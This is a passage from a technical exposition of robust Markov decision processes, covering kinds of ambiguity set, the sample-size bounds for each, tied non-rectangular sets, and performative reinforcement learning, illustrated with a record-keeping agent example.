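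The L∞ distance suits some tasks better than L1, even without weights. With five equally likely next states and 100 observations of one action, the L1 ball at 95 per cent confidence lets the adversary move 0.18 of the probability in total, while the L∞ ball limits each state's change to 0.163. If one state has a value of −5 and the others 0, the worst-case loss is 0.90 for L1 and 0.81 for L∞. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the loss is larger for L∞, at 0.98 compared with 0.72, because the adversary can change several probabilities by up to 0.163 each.

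Bayesian sets can be smaller still if they don't have to contain the true kernel. For a given value function, a guarantee only requires that the set's lowest expected next value is no higher than the true one. *Beyond Confidence Regions* uses this idea, and Ou and Bi describe its method:

1. For a value function v, use the posterior to find a level that the true expected next value exceeds with the chosen probability.
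2. For each state-action pair, build a small set that contains at least one distribution whose expected value is at or below that level.
3. Solve the robust MDP and apply the same test to the value function that results.
4. If the set passes for every pair, stop. Otherwise, add this value function to the list, enlarge the set to cover it as well, and repeat.

Suppose 90 of 100 direct sends succeeded, and the planner initially considered all success probabilities equally likely. Under the posterior, the success rate is above about 0.84 with 95 per cent probability. If "saved" is worth 10 and "damaged" 2, a set containing only the probability 0.84 gives a guaranteed next value of about 8.7. The set almost certainly doesn't contain the true success rate, but the guarantee still holds with 95 per cent probability. The L1 formula, applied to this one pair, allows rates down to 0.75, which lowers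 the guaranteed value to about 8.0.

The 95 per cent here depends on the planner's prior beliefs as well as the data. It also depends on "saved" being the better state, so the method has to repeat its test whenever the value function changes.

Neither weighted nor Bayesian sets are a safe default for environment shift. The weights make changes towards very bad states count more towards the set's size limit, which is justified when the data show that estimation errors of this kind are unlikely. But a new software version can cause such changes, and the old data provide no information about how likely they are.

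### How much data each distance needs

Researchers have also worked out how many samples it takes to find a nearly optimal robust policy when the radius is fixed in advance. They assume a simulator of the nominal environment from which the planner can sample any state-action pair at will. The target is a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible, with rewards between 0 and 1. An ordinary MDP needs about

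$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For total variation balls of radius σ, Shi and colleagues show that the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This is never larger than for an ordinary MDP. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times smaller.

A robust problem can need less data because the adversary brings the values of the states closer together, so sampling errors matter less. From any state, it can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state, so no state can be much better than the others. Shi and colleagues prove that the state values under any fixed policy differ by at most 1/(γ max{1 − γ, σ}). In the example, this bound is about 10 instead of 100.

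For chi-squared balls, the number of samples is the ordinary one multiplied by a factor between

$$1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt\sigma,\,\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the chi-squared problem needs about 11 to 33 times as many samples as an ordinary MDP. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the chi-squared ball, which depends strongly on its centre. For example, with two outcomes and a chi-squared radius of 1, a nominal error probability of 0.001 gives a worst case of 0.033, and one of 0.002 gives 0.047. An estimation error of 0.001 therefore changes the worst case by 0.014. With a total variation ball, the worst case would change by only 0.001.

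The November 2026 paper by Wang, Bastian and colleagues gives the first lower bounds for KL balls of every radius, along with tighter upper bounds. The amount of data depends on the radius and on p_min, the smallest positive nominal probability:

- For a very small radius, below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the problem needs about as many samples as an ordinary MDP.
- For a moderate radius, it needs more. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the factor is between about 10 and 30. At σ = 2 it is in the hundreds.
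- For a radius of at least log(1/p_min), which is 3.0 in this example, the number falls to about SA/p_min and no longer depends on ε.

The fall at the end occurs because the adversary can choose any outcome that is possible under the nominal kernel, so the planner needs to learn which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Needing less data is no advantage here, since the policy prepares for the worst possible outcome at every step. For intermediate radii, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p_min, whichever is larger.

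These results don't show that total variation is the best distance. The same σ means something different for each distance, as the three-state example showed. The results also measure success against the chosen set, so a policy can come within ε of the best robust value for a set that omits the change the agent later encounters.

### A radius for future change

Bayesian and weighted sets shrink as the logs grow, just as ordinary L1 balls do. The sample-size results hold for a given radius. To protect against environment shift, the planner has to add to the radius a second part that doesn't shrink as the logs grow.

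With L1 balls, the planner can add the bound on estimation error to the bound on how much the environment changes. If the estimate is within 0.165 of the old kernel and the new kernel is within 0.30 of the old one, the new kernel is within 0.465 of the estimate. This also works for total variation, and for the Wasserstein distance if the distances between states obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). It doesn't work for KL or chi-squared.

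Past changes are the most direct evidence. The planner can estimate the success rates before and after each of a supplier's releases and compute the distances between them. Suppose the largest change in 12 releases was a fall in the success rate from 0.90 to 0.75, an L1 distance of 0.30. If the next release is no different in kind from the earlier ones, the chance that its change exceeds 0.30 is at most 1 in 13. With 19 past releases, the chance of exceeding the largest past change would be at most 1 in 20.

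Sampling noise in such records makes the service look more variable than it is. If the success rate stayed at 0.9, with 1,000 calls before a release and 1,000 after, the measured L1 distance would still average about 0.02. More seriously, a supplier's next release may be a complete rewrite, which the record of minor updates doesn't cover.

Expert scenarios can fill some of that gap. Engineers usually can't say whether a KL radius should be 0.1 or 0.3, but they may be able to say what would happen if the supplier began rejecting every third valid call. If this lowered the success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the change would be 0.6 in L1 distance, 0.31 in KL and 1.0 in chi-squared. If a scenario includes an outcome with a nominal probability of zero, its KL distance is infinite, so a KL ball can't represent it. A ball large enough for one scenario also contains many changes that nobody proposed,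 so it can be better to build the set from the scenarios themselves and keep their common causes.

It also helps to solve the problem for several radii and see where the preferred policy changes. In the record-keeping example, a direct send had a nominal value of 8.28 and a dry run 7.64. With an L1 radius of ψ, the direct send is worth 8.28 − 3.6ψ in the worst case. If the dry run had the same radius, its value would fall at the same rate, so a larger radius would lower the guarantee but the agent would still choose the direct send.

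The choice changes only if the planner trusts one action more than the other. In the table, the dry run's assumed radius is half that of the direct send.

| Radius for direct send | Direct send, worst case | Dry run, worst case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.28 | 7.64 | Direct send |
| 0.2 | 7.56 | 7.28 | Direct send |
| 0.4 | 6.84 | 6.92 | Dry run |
| 0.6 | 6.12 | 6.56 | Dry run |

The two values cross at a radius of about 0.36, where the direct send succeeds 72 per cent of the time. The planner can therefore choose without an exact radius, by judging whether the success rate could plausibly fall below 72 per cent and whether protection against that is worth the 0.64 in value that the dry run gives up if nothing changes. In a full MDP, the next-state values also change with the radius, so the planner has to solve the problem again for each point on the curve. Tests before and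 after deployment can then show whether the chosen radius was large enough.

Ou and Bi describe a related approach, robust satisficing, in which the planner sets an acceptable return as the target instead of choosing a radius. The policy may miss the target in environments far from the nominal one, and the planner looks for the policy whose shortfall grows most slowly with distance. A planner can also use the curve to find the largest radius at which a policy still meets a target. If the agent needs a value of at least 6.5, the direct send meets it up to a radius of 0.49. The dry run meets it up to a radius of about 0.32 on its own scale, or 0.63 on the table's scale.

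## Narrower sets that keep changes tied together

Researchers have proposed several narrower sets that exclude the impossible combinations of changes that rectangular sets allow. Each either limits which ties between changes a planner can express or takes more computation to solve, and some give the same robust value as a rectangular set.

### Shared factors

In a factor set, whose technical name is r-rectangular, every next-state distribution is a mixture of the same r distributions, called factors:

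$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^{i},\qquad w^{i}\in\mathcal{W}^{i}$$

The weights u_sa(i) are known and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. The adversary picks each factor wⁱ from its own set 𝒲ⁱ, independently of the others, but the same factors apply in every state.

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) argued for this model in *Robust Markov Decision Process* with a medical example, where the states are a patient's health conditions and the actions are treatments. Genetics and demographics influence the transitions out of every condition, so errors in the estimated transitions should be related. Their algorithm uses robust value iteration to find an optimal policy, which can be stationary and deterministic. In two test problems, this policy had a better worst case and nominal return than the robust policy for an s-rectangular set. They concluded that factor sets are less conservative.

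A theorem in Grand-Clément's 2026 notes changes how to read that conclusion. If rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor set has the same robust value as its own (s,a)-rectangular extension. The reasoning is short:

1. In one Bellman update, the adversary wants the lowest expected next value for each state-action pair.
2. That expected value is a weighted average of the expected values under the r factors.
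3. The weights can't be negative, so the adversary does best by making every factor as bad as its set allows.
4. The same factors are therefore worst for every pair. A single kernel in the factor set is the worst one everywhere, and removing the ties gives the adversary nothing more.

Suppose the record-keeping agent's supplier handles each call on either a normal server or an overloaded one. The normal server saves the record with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and the overloaded one with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Invoices reach the overloaded server 10 per cent of the time and addresses 40 per cent. The lowest success probabilities are 0.795 for invoices and 0.63 for addresses. Both occur when the normal server's probability is 0.85 and the overloaded server's is 0.3, so an adversary that could treat invoices and addresses separately would choose the same values for both.

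The theorem covers Goyal and Grand-Clément's setting because their rewards depend only on the state and action. The s-rectangular extension lies between the factor set and the (s,a)-extension, so it has the same robust value too. If a factor set has a higher robust value than some s-rectangular set, the s-rectangular set must contain kernels outside the factor set's extension. The higher value then comes from narrower ranges for individual transitions, and a planner could get the same value from a rectangular set with those ranges. Factors can still save computation, since each sweep needs r minimizations instead of one for every state-action pair.

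Independent factors also can't express the constraint that exactly one of two interfaces works. When rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor set always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policy in that example has to choose between the interfaces by coin flip.

### Factor sets when rewards depend on the next state

If rewards do depend on the next state, the ties can matter even with a single factor. An example from Grand-Clément's notes has two states, and the next state is the first one with an unknown probability p, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent bets on whether the state will stay the same or change. A correct bet earns 0 for staying and 1 for changing, and a wrong bet loses 1.

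With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33. A policy that treats an early state as evidence about p and bets accordingly from then on guarantees −2.66. In the (s,a)-rectangular extension, every bet can lose, so the robust value is −10.

However, even evaluating one policy becomes NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another. Each point is a state, there is only one action, and the adversary picks one distribution p over the points that applies at every step. A move earns 0 if it follows a connection and 1 if it doesn't. With a discount factor of ½, the return is 1 − pᵀAp, where A is the table of connections. By a known theorem, the lowest possible return is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest connected group. Evaluating the policy therefore also solves the network problem.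 For example, a worst case of ⅓ means that the largest group has three members.

### Budgets on deviations

A deviation budget is the limit described earlier on how often the kernel can depart from the nominal one. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) introduced two versions, which differ in what the agent can observe.

In the version with fixed deviations, the adversary chooses up to D deviating states before the run, and the agent doesn't learn which they are. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if each state's parameters can vary only along a line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

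In the adaptive version, at most D steps of a run deviate, and the agent finds out after each step whether it did. Dynamic programming then works if the state includes the number d of deviations still available:

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\,\min\Big\{q_t(s,d,a,\bar P),\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}q_t(s,d-1,a,P)\Big\}$$

Here P̄ is the nominal kernel, and q_t is the immediate reward plus the expected value at the next step. The adversary chooses between the nominal kernel, which leaves the budget intact, and the worst deviation, which uses one unit. When no budget is left, it must choose the nominal kernel.

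Suppose the record-keeping agent has ten records to update and earns 1 for each one saved. A direct send succeeds with probability 0.9, or 0.6 if the step deviates, and asking staff always succeeds with probability 0.8. If every step could deviate, the agent should always ask staff, which guarantees an expected total of 8. If only one step can deviate, it can guarantee 8.7. It sends directly while more than three records remain, because asking staff for all of them would lose 0.1 per record, which adds up to more than the 0.3 it could lose to a deviation. If the deviation hasn't happened when two records are left, it switches to asking staff.

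Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the budget. If state s deviates with probability αₛ, independently of the others, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is no more than

$$\sum_s\alpha_s+\frac{L}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s\alpha_s}{L}}\right),\qquad L=\log\frac1\delta$$

For 40 record types that each change with probability 0.05, the 95 per cent bound is 6.6, so a budget of 6 is enough. An exact binomial calculation gives a budget of 4. The planner needs only the probabilities of deviation, not how likely each kind of deviation is.

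The calculation fails if the deviations have a common cause. If one new interface version changes all 40 types at once with probability 0.05, the expected number of changes is still 2, but a budget of 6 excludes the only deviation that can happen, in which all 40 types change.

For the adaptive version, Mannor and colleagues describe two situations in which the agent can recognize a deviation. In the first, there is an external signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash. In the second, the nominal and deviating distributions overlap so little that the outcome reveals the deviation. A drop in a call's success probability from 0.9 to 0.6 meets neither condition, since one failed call is consistent with both probabilities.

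### What earlier transitions rule out

Ou and Bi describe a generalization from 2016, the k-rectangular set. Suppose the agent has seen the transition probabilities in the states it has visited. These rule out some kernels and leave a smaller set of possibilities for the remaining states. The ambiguity set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most k different sets of possibilities can arise this way.

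An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because what the agent sees in one state doesn't affect any other. A budget of D deviations has k = D + 1, one for each possible number of deviations left. The 40 record types that change versions together have k = 3, because the remaining types are all on the old version, all on the new version, or possibly on either if the agent has seen nothing yet.

The planner adds a label for the current set of possibilities to the state and solves the enlarged problem by dynamic programming. The new problem has at most k times as many states. Grand-Clément points out several limits:

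- The agent must observe the transition probabilities themselves, which is much more than seeing the next state.
- The theory covers runs of fixed length in which the agent visits each state at most once. It is unclear how to extend it to runs without a fixed end.
- Some simple sets need a very large k. One example is a union of several s-rectangular sets.

### Mixtures of scenarios

Planners often have a few complete scenarios, such as low, normal and peak demand, each with its own kernel Pₖ. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, build an ambiguity set from mixtures of such kernels:

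$$\mathcal{P}_s=\Big\{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(\cdot\mid s,\cdot)\;:\;w\in W\Big\}$$

In this set, the adversary chooses the weights w separately in each state, so the set is s-rectangular. If W allows all weights, it is the smallest convex s-rectangular set that contains the scenarios. The set keeps the ties between actions in the same state, but the adversary can apply peak demand in one state and low demand in the next. A variant with separate weights for each action also removes the ties within a state.

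For the 40 record types, such a mixture brings back all the combinations of old and new versions that the planner had excluded. The planner can limit the damage by restricting W. If the new version's weight can't exceed 0.2, the success probability in each state stays at 0.84 or more, whereas with unrestricted weights it can fall to 0.6. But such a restriction also excludes a complete switch to the new version.

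The model's main advantage is computational. The algorithm needs only samples from a simulator of each scenario, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states, so it also works for continuous quantities such as a drone's position and speed. It gets within ε of the best robust value using on the order of 1/ε² samples, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee holds up to the error in the formula that approximates the value function.

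If the weights are the same in all states, the set is the convex hull of the scenarios and is no longer rectangular. It includes environments that redraw the scenario at every step. A planner who believes that one scenario holds for the whole run should use the finite set of scenarios without mixtures.

### A few unknown parameters

Several transition probabilities may depend on the same unknown quantities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities and the coefficients v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position.

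Their method first computes a confidence interval for each probability from the logs. Each interval limits the parameters, and the region 𝒰 contains the parameter values that satisfy all the limits. The method then uses this region to narrow the intervals.

For example, suppose invoices succeed with probability θ₁ and contracts with probability θ₂, and that the intervals estimated from the logs are 0.85 to 0.95 for θ₁ and 0.5 to 0.7 for θ₂. Suppose also that addresses succeed with probability (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, but the agent has sent so few that their interval is 0.4 to 1. Averaging the endpoints of the other two intervals narrows it to 0.675 to 0.825.

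The set of kernels with parameters in 𝒰 keeps all the ties, but planning with it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace it with larger sets that are rectangular. From tightest to loosest, these are:

- Local projections. The adversary picks parameters from 𝒰 separately for each state-action pair. Every update of a pair requires solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.
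- Expression ranges. The planner computes the lowest and highest value of each distinct probability formula over 𝒰. This takes two linear programs per formula, after which planning is as fast as with ordinary intervals.
- Parameter ranges. The planner computes a range for each parameter and ignores the ties between parameters. This takes only two linear programs per parameter.

Expression ranges are never wider than the original intervals, but parameter ranges can be. If a formula multiplies parameters together, the method replaces the products with linear bounds.

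The researchers compared the sets on standard test problems, using 100,000 simulated runs for each and a confidence level of 99.9 per cent. The table shows the total computing time and the lower and upper bounds that each set gives for the true model's optimal policy.

| Problem | Original intervals | Parameter ranges | Expression ranges | Local projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 294,458 states | 0.628–0.920 (688 s) | 0.550–0.928 (878 s) | 0.754–0.850 (883 s) | 0.769–0.838 (4,464 s) |
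| Mars rover, 191,868 states | 0–0.797 (92 s) | 0.177–0.833 (137 s) | 0.488–0.515 (115 s) | None within 2 hours |
| Parallel betting, 151,556 states | 13–110 (21 s) | 25.4–31.7 (666 s) | None within 2 hours | None within 2 hours |

For the rover, the original intervals guarantee nothing, while expression ranges guarantee a success probability of at least 0.488 and take 23 seconds longer to compute. Expression ranges are usually the best compromise between a strong guarantee and a short computing time, but they fail on the largest betting problem because it has 185,209 distinct formulas.

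The improvement comes from combining the data before planning, not from keeping changes tied together during planning, since all three solvable sets let the adversary use different parameters for different state-action pairs. A planner who suspects that estimation error makes a rectangular set too cautious should try combining the data first, because the fast algorithms still work.

The method relies on the formulas being right. If no parameter values satisfy all the limits, 𝒰 is empty. With correct formulas and 99.9 per cent confidence, the probability of this is at most 0.1 per cent, so an empty 𝒰 is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong, and the planner can go back to the original intervals. If the formulas are wrong but 𝒰 isn't empty, the planner gets no warning and the guarantee may not hold.

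### Gradient methods for general sets

When none of these structures fits, a planner can try to improve a policy step by step. The usual method, projected subgradient descent, finds the worst kernel for the current policy, changes the action probabilities slightly in the direction that helps most under that kernel, and repeats. It requires only a way to find the worst kernel, which is easy for a short list of scenarios.

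Earlier papers claimed that this method finds a nearly optimal policy for any closed and bounded ambiguity set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) disproved the claim with an example that has three states, two actions and only two kernels. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case cost is 0.1 for always choosing the first action and 0.505 for always choosing the second. But any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so the method stays stuck there if it starts at that policy and takes small steps.

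Better step sizes or more computing time wouldn't fix this in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for a finite list of kernels can be NP-hard. The same is true if the transitions are (s,a)-rectangular but the costs are tied together.

They also give two conditions, either of which is enough for the method to work if the run can start in any state. The first is that each policy has only one worst kernel. The second is that each policy has a robust action-value function, a single function that gives the worst-case value of every action in every state. The (s,a)-rectangular sets meet the second condition, as do factor sets with costs that ignore the next state. Under either condition, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates to get within ε of the optimum. It is still unknown whether the property behind this guarantee holds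 for s-rectangular sets, but dynamic programming solves those problems.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) extends gradient methods to systems that change continuously, but notes that its guarantee may also require rectangularity.

Gradient steps can still find a useful policy. For a short list of scenarios, the planner can start the search from several policies, compute the return of each resulting policy under every scenario, and keep the one with the highest worst-case return. The gap between that return and the upper bound described earlier (the best return achievable under the least favourable scenario) shows how much improvement could remain.

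### One size limit for the whole kernel

A coupled norm set limits the total size of the changes over all states and actions, so a large change in one place leaves less for the others. This suits estimation errors, which are unlikely to be at their largest everywhere. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) evaluates a policy on such a set as follows:

1. Choose a way to divide the total limit among the state-action pairs. This gives an (s,a)-rectangular set.
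2. Compute the policy's worst-case return for that set, for which there is an explicit formula.
3. Find the division with the lowest worst-case return.

The paper argues that s-rectangular sets are overly cautious because their volume can exceed that of the coupled set by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of states. But volume overstates the difference in robust value. Suppose equal small changes in each of 100 states lower the return equally, and the coupled set limits the square root of the sum of squared changes. If changes in a single state can lower the return by at most 1, the coupled set allows a total loss of about 10, compared with 100 for the rectangular set. This is a large difference, but the ratio grows only with the square root of the number of states. If the return depends mainly on one state, the two sets give nearly the same robust value.

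The method evaluates a given policy but does not find the best one. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) reports that evaluation takes polynomial time for the 1-norm.

### Learning as a robust policy

Wang and Si avoid the search for a robust policy by changing the objective to the average reward per step over an unlimited run. Reward lost during a finite learning period then doesn't affect the average. The ambiguity set can tie changes together in any way, and the kernel can be any member of the set, but it must stay the same for the whole run.

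Their result concerns regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have expected from the best policy for the true kernel and the reward it collected. If a learning algorithm's regret per step goes to zero under every kernel in the set, the algorithm is an optimal robust policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Under any given kernel, no policy can have a higher long-run average than the best policy for that kernel.
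2. The robust value therefore can't exceed the lowest of these best averages over the set.
3. The learning algorithm reaches the best average under every kernel, so its worst case equals this limit.

In the two-interface example, the agent sends a record at every second step. If only one interface works, the agent soon learns which to use and averages ½ per step, the same as if it had known from the start. If mixtures are also possible, the robust value is ¼.

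The result requires that mistakes are reversible. Wang and Si assume weak communication, which means that under each kernel the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. In their counterexample, a single decision leads permanently either to a state with reward 1 per step or to one with reward 0, and the kernel determines which action leads where. The best guarantee is then ½, although an agent that knew the kernel would always get 1. The condition fails if an agent can irreversibly delete a customer database.

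A policy with the best long-run average can also perform badly for a long time. With typical learning algorithms, the total shortfall can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Wang and Si reduce it to a constant with a policy that runs in increasingly long stages:

1. Find the kernel with the lowest best average, and start each stage with the optimal policy for it.
2. Test continually whether the observed transitions fit that kernel.
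3. If they don't, switch to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage.
4. Make false alarms rarer in each new stage.

For ten scenarios, the first step requires solving ten ordinary MDPs. This does not conflict with the hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues, which concerns discounted costs and policies without memory.

The table compares the sets for an environment that stays fixed during the run, except for the adaptive budget and the k-rectangular set, where the adversary chooses as the run proceeds.

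| Set | Tie it preserves | Does dynamic programming work? | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, rewards ignore the next state | Shared factors, with no effect on the robust value | Yes | No |
| Factors, rewards depend on the next state | Shared factors | Not in general | It can |
| Budget, agent sees deviations | Number of deviations in a run | Yes, with the remaining budget in the state | Only to count deviations |
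| Budget, deviating states fixed and hidden | Number of deviating states | Not in general | It can |
| k-rectangular | What earlier transitions rule out later | Yes, with up to k copies of each state | Only to track what is still possible |
| Scenario mixture, weights chosen per state | Ties between actions in one state | Yes | No, if the allowed weights form a convex set |
| One scenario for the whole run | All ties within each scenario | Not in general | Yes, to identify the scenario |
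| Shared parameters, exact set | All ties through the parameters | Not in general | It can |
| Shared parameters, rectangular versions | None during planning, but the ranges are narrower | Yes | No |
| Coupled norm | Total size of all changes | Not in general, but special evaluation methods exist | It can |
| Any set, average reward, reversible mistakes | All | Not in general, but a learning algorithm can replace it | Yes, the learning algorithm depends on it |

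## When the agent's own behaviour changes its environment

A deployed agent can change the transition kernel it faces. A website may tighten its blocking rules after a month of automated requests, or a fast service may slow down once thousands of agents use it. An ordinary ambiguity set can cover such reactions if it is large enough, but it does not model how they depend on the agent's policy.

### Changing the state and changing the kernel

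An ordinary MDP can model many effects of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the record-keeping agent's supplier rejects calls beyond 100 an hour. If the state includes the number of calls left, each call moves the agent to a state with fewer left, and the kernel is the same whichever policy the operator deploys.

Suppose instead that the supplier reviews its traffic every month and moves heavy users of direct sends to a slower server. A direct send from the same state then succeeds less often under a policy that relies on direct sends, so the kernel depends on the policy. The planner can check for this by asking whether the same action in the same state would have different results if another policy had been running for the past few months.

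A policy always influences which states the agent visits, and so which data the operator collects. In performative reinforcement learning, the policy also changes the process that generates the data, as Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) point out in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Their examples are recommender systems and chatbots, which can change what users want and so how they behave.

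When an environment reacts to the agent's behaviour, the designer can sometimes model the reaction by adding a variable to the state. Suppose a website keeps a suspicion score for each visitor and raises it after every rapid request. It blocks 2 per cent of requests when the score is low and 50 per cent when it is high. If the agent can see the score, the designer can add it to the state, and the agent can then slow down before the score gets too high. If the score is hidden but depends only on the agent's own recent requests, the designer can use a count of those requests instead.

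This doesn't work if the website scores all copies of the agent together. With 1,000 copies, one copy's requests barely affect the score, so the score looks to each copy like a fixed property of the website. But all the copies use the same policy, so the policy still determines the score. A similar problem arises if the website reacts only after a run has ended, because the reaction then affects later runs.

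The usual approach is to treat the transition kernel as a function of the policy, written P_π. A planner could instead model all the copies over many months as one large MDP, in which each action is the choice of a policy and the state describes the website's current rules. But each deployment would supply only one observation, so there would rarely be enough data.

### When an ordinary ambiguity set is enough

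A robust guarantee covers every kernel in the ambiguity set, so the planner doesn't need a model of how the environment reacts to the policy, as long as the resulting kernel P_π is in the set. If the set is rectangular, Grand-Clément's theorems on history-dependent adversaries extend the guarantee to environments that react at every step of a run. If the reaction also changes the rewards, the planner has to allow for a range of rewards.

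The planner chooses the ambiguity set before finding out which policy is best, so the safe approach is to include the environment's reaction to every policy the planner could choose. Such a set may be very loose. A set fitted to data from an old policy, however, may leave out the environment's reaction to the new one.

Suppose the agent can send each request by a fast route or a slow one. The slow route succeeds with probability 0.5. All copies of the agent share the fast route, which gets worse with use: if they send a share x of their requests through it, it succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.8x. A success earns 1, so the average value of a request is

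$$x(0.9-0.8x)+(1-x)\,0.5=0.5+0.4x-0.8x^2$$

One planner has data from a period when the agent used only the slow route, so x was 0. Occasional test calls on the fast route succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the planner allows a range of 0.8 to 1.0. Every value in that range is above 0.5, so the robust policy sends all requests by the fast route, with a calculated worst-case value of 0.8. After deployment, x is 1 and the fast route succeeds 10 per cent of the time. More test calls would have narrowed the range around 0.9 and raised the calculated worst-case value, but the policy's actual value would still have been 0.1.

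Another planner uses a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which contains every possible reaction. The worst case for the fast route is then 0.1, so the robust policy uses only the slow route. Its guaranteed value and actual value are both 0.5, but sending a quarter of the requests by the fast route would have yielded 0.55.

No fixed range for the fast route would have made that policy uniquely optimal. If the lowest success probability in the range is L, the robust value is xL + (1 − x)0.5, which is linear in x. The best share x is therefore 0 or 1, unless L is exactly 0.5, when all shares are equally good.

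A planner who knows roughly how the environment reacts can check a set for this kind of looseness. In the example, a planner using the wide set rejects the fast route because the set includes a success probability of 0.1, which occurs only if the agent sends everything that way. The recommended policy therefore protects against a reaction that only a different policy would cause.

### Retraining after each deployment

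Many operators deal with a changed environment by collecting new data and computing a new policy. In the two-route example, exact retraining never converges. When x is 0, the fast route succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the next policy uses only the fast route. Its success rate then falls to 10 per cent, so the policy after that uses only the slow route, and the cycle repeats. Each policy is optimal for the data used to compute it, but the average value over the cycle is 0.3, compared with 0.5 from always using the slow route.

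If x is 0.5, both routes succeed half the time, and new data give no reason to change the policy. The table compares this share with the others.

| Share sent by the fast route | Fast route's success rate | Value | Which method recommends it | Share after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | Set containing every reaction | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.55 | Optimizing with the reaction included | 1 |
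| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | None of these, but new data support it | Any share, since the routes tie |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Set fitted at x = 0 | 0 |

Retraining moves away from the best share because it treats the fast route's success rate as fixed. At x = 0.25, one copy of the agent would gain by sending more of its requests by the fast route. But if all copies do so, they lower the success rate for one another, and the loss outweighs the gain.

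### Stable and optimal policies

Perdomo and colleagues studied this feedback for predictive models in *Performative Prediction* (2020), where "performative" means that a prediction influences what it predicts. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents whose policies change both the transitions and the rewards. Their model includes a response map, which assigns to each policy π the environment that results from deploying it:

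$$\pi\ \mapsto\ M(\pi)=(P_\pi,\,r_\pi)$$

Write R(π, M(π′)) for the return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy π_O is performatively optimal, and a policy π_S is performatively stable, if

$$\pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}R(\pi,M(\pi))\qquad\qquad \pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}R(\pi,M(\pi_S))$$

To find the optimal policy, we evaluate each candidate in the environment it would produce. To check whether π_S is stable, we instead evaluate all candidates in the environment π_S has already produced, as retraining does. In the two-route example, the optimal share is 0.25 and the stable share is 0.5.

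Mandal and colleagues give an example in which a stable policy earns less than another policy. An agent has one state and two actions, a and b, and chooses a with probability θ. Action a earns ½ − εθ and action b earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Always choosing b is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing a for a quarter of the steps earns ½ + ε/8 on average, because using a raises the reward for b. Retraining can't find this mixed policy, because b earns at least as much as a in every environment.

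A stable policy may not exist. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) use an example in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. Retraining to minimize the squared error makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No prediction is stable, although ½ is optimal.

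The cause is the sudden jump in the outcome at ½. Such jumps are common when people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students below a cutoff, and students' chances of graduating change abruptly at that cutoff. An agent would face a similar jump if a supplier blocked customers who exceeded a fixed number of calls.

### When retraining settles

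To rule out such jumps, Mandal and colleagues assume that a small change in behaviour causes only a small change in the environment. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure d, which gives the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action in each state. The sensitivity assumption is

$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|_2\le\varepsilon_r\|d-d'\|_2\qquad\qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|_2\le\varepsilon_p\|d-d'\|_2$$

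for any two occupancy measures d and d′. The constants ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions react.

This assumption guarantees that a stable policy exists, but not that retraining finds it. The two-route example satisfies it, and exact retraining still cycles. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from the return at each retraining step, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. They prove that retraining then converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized return, provided that

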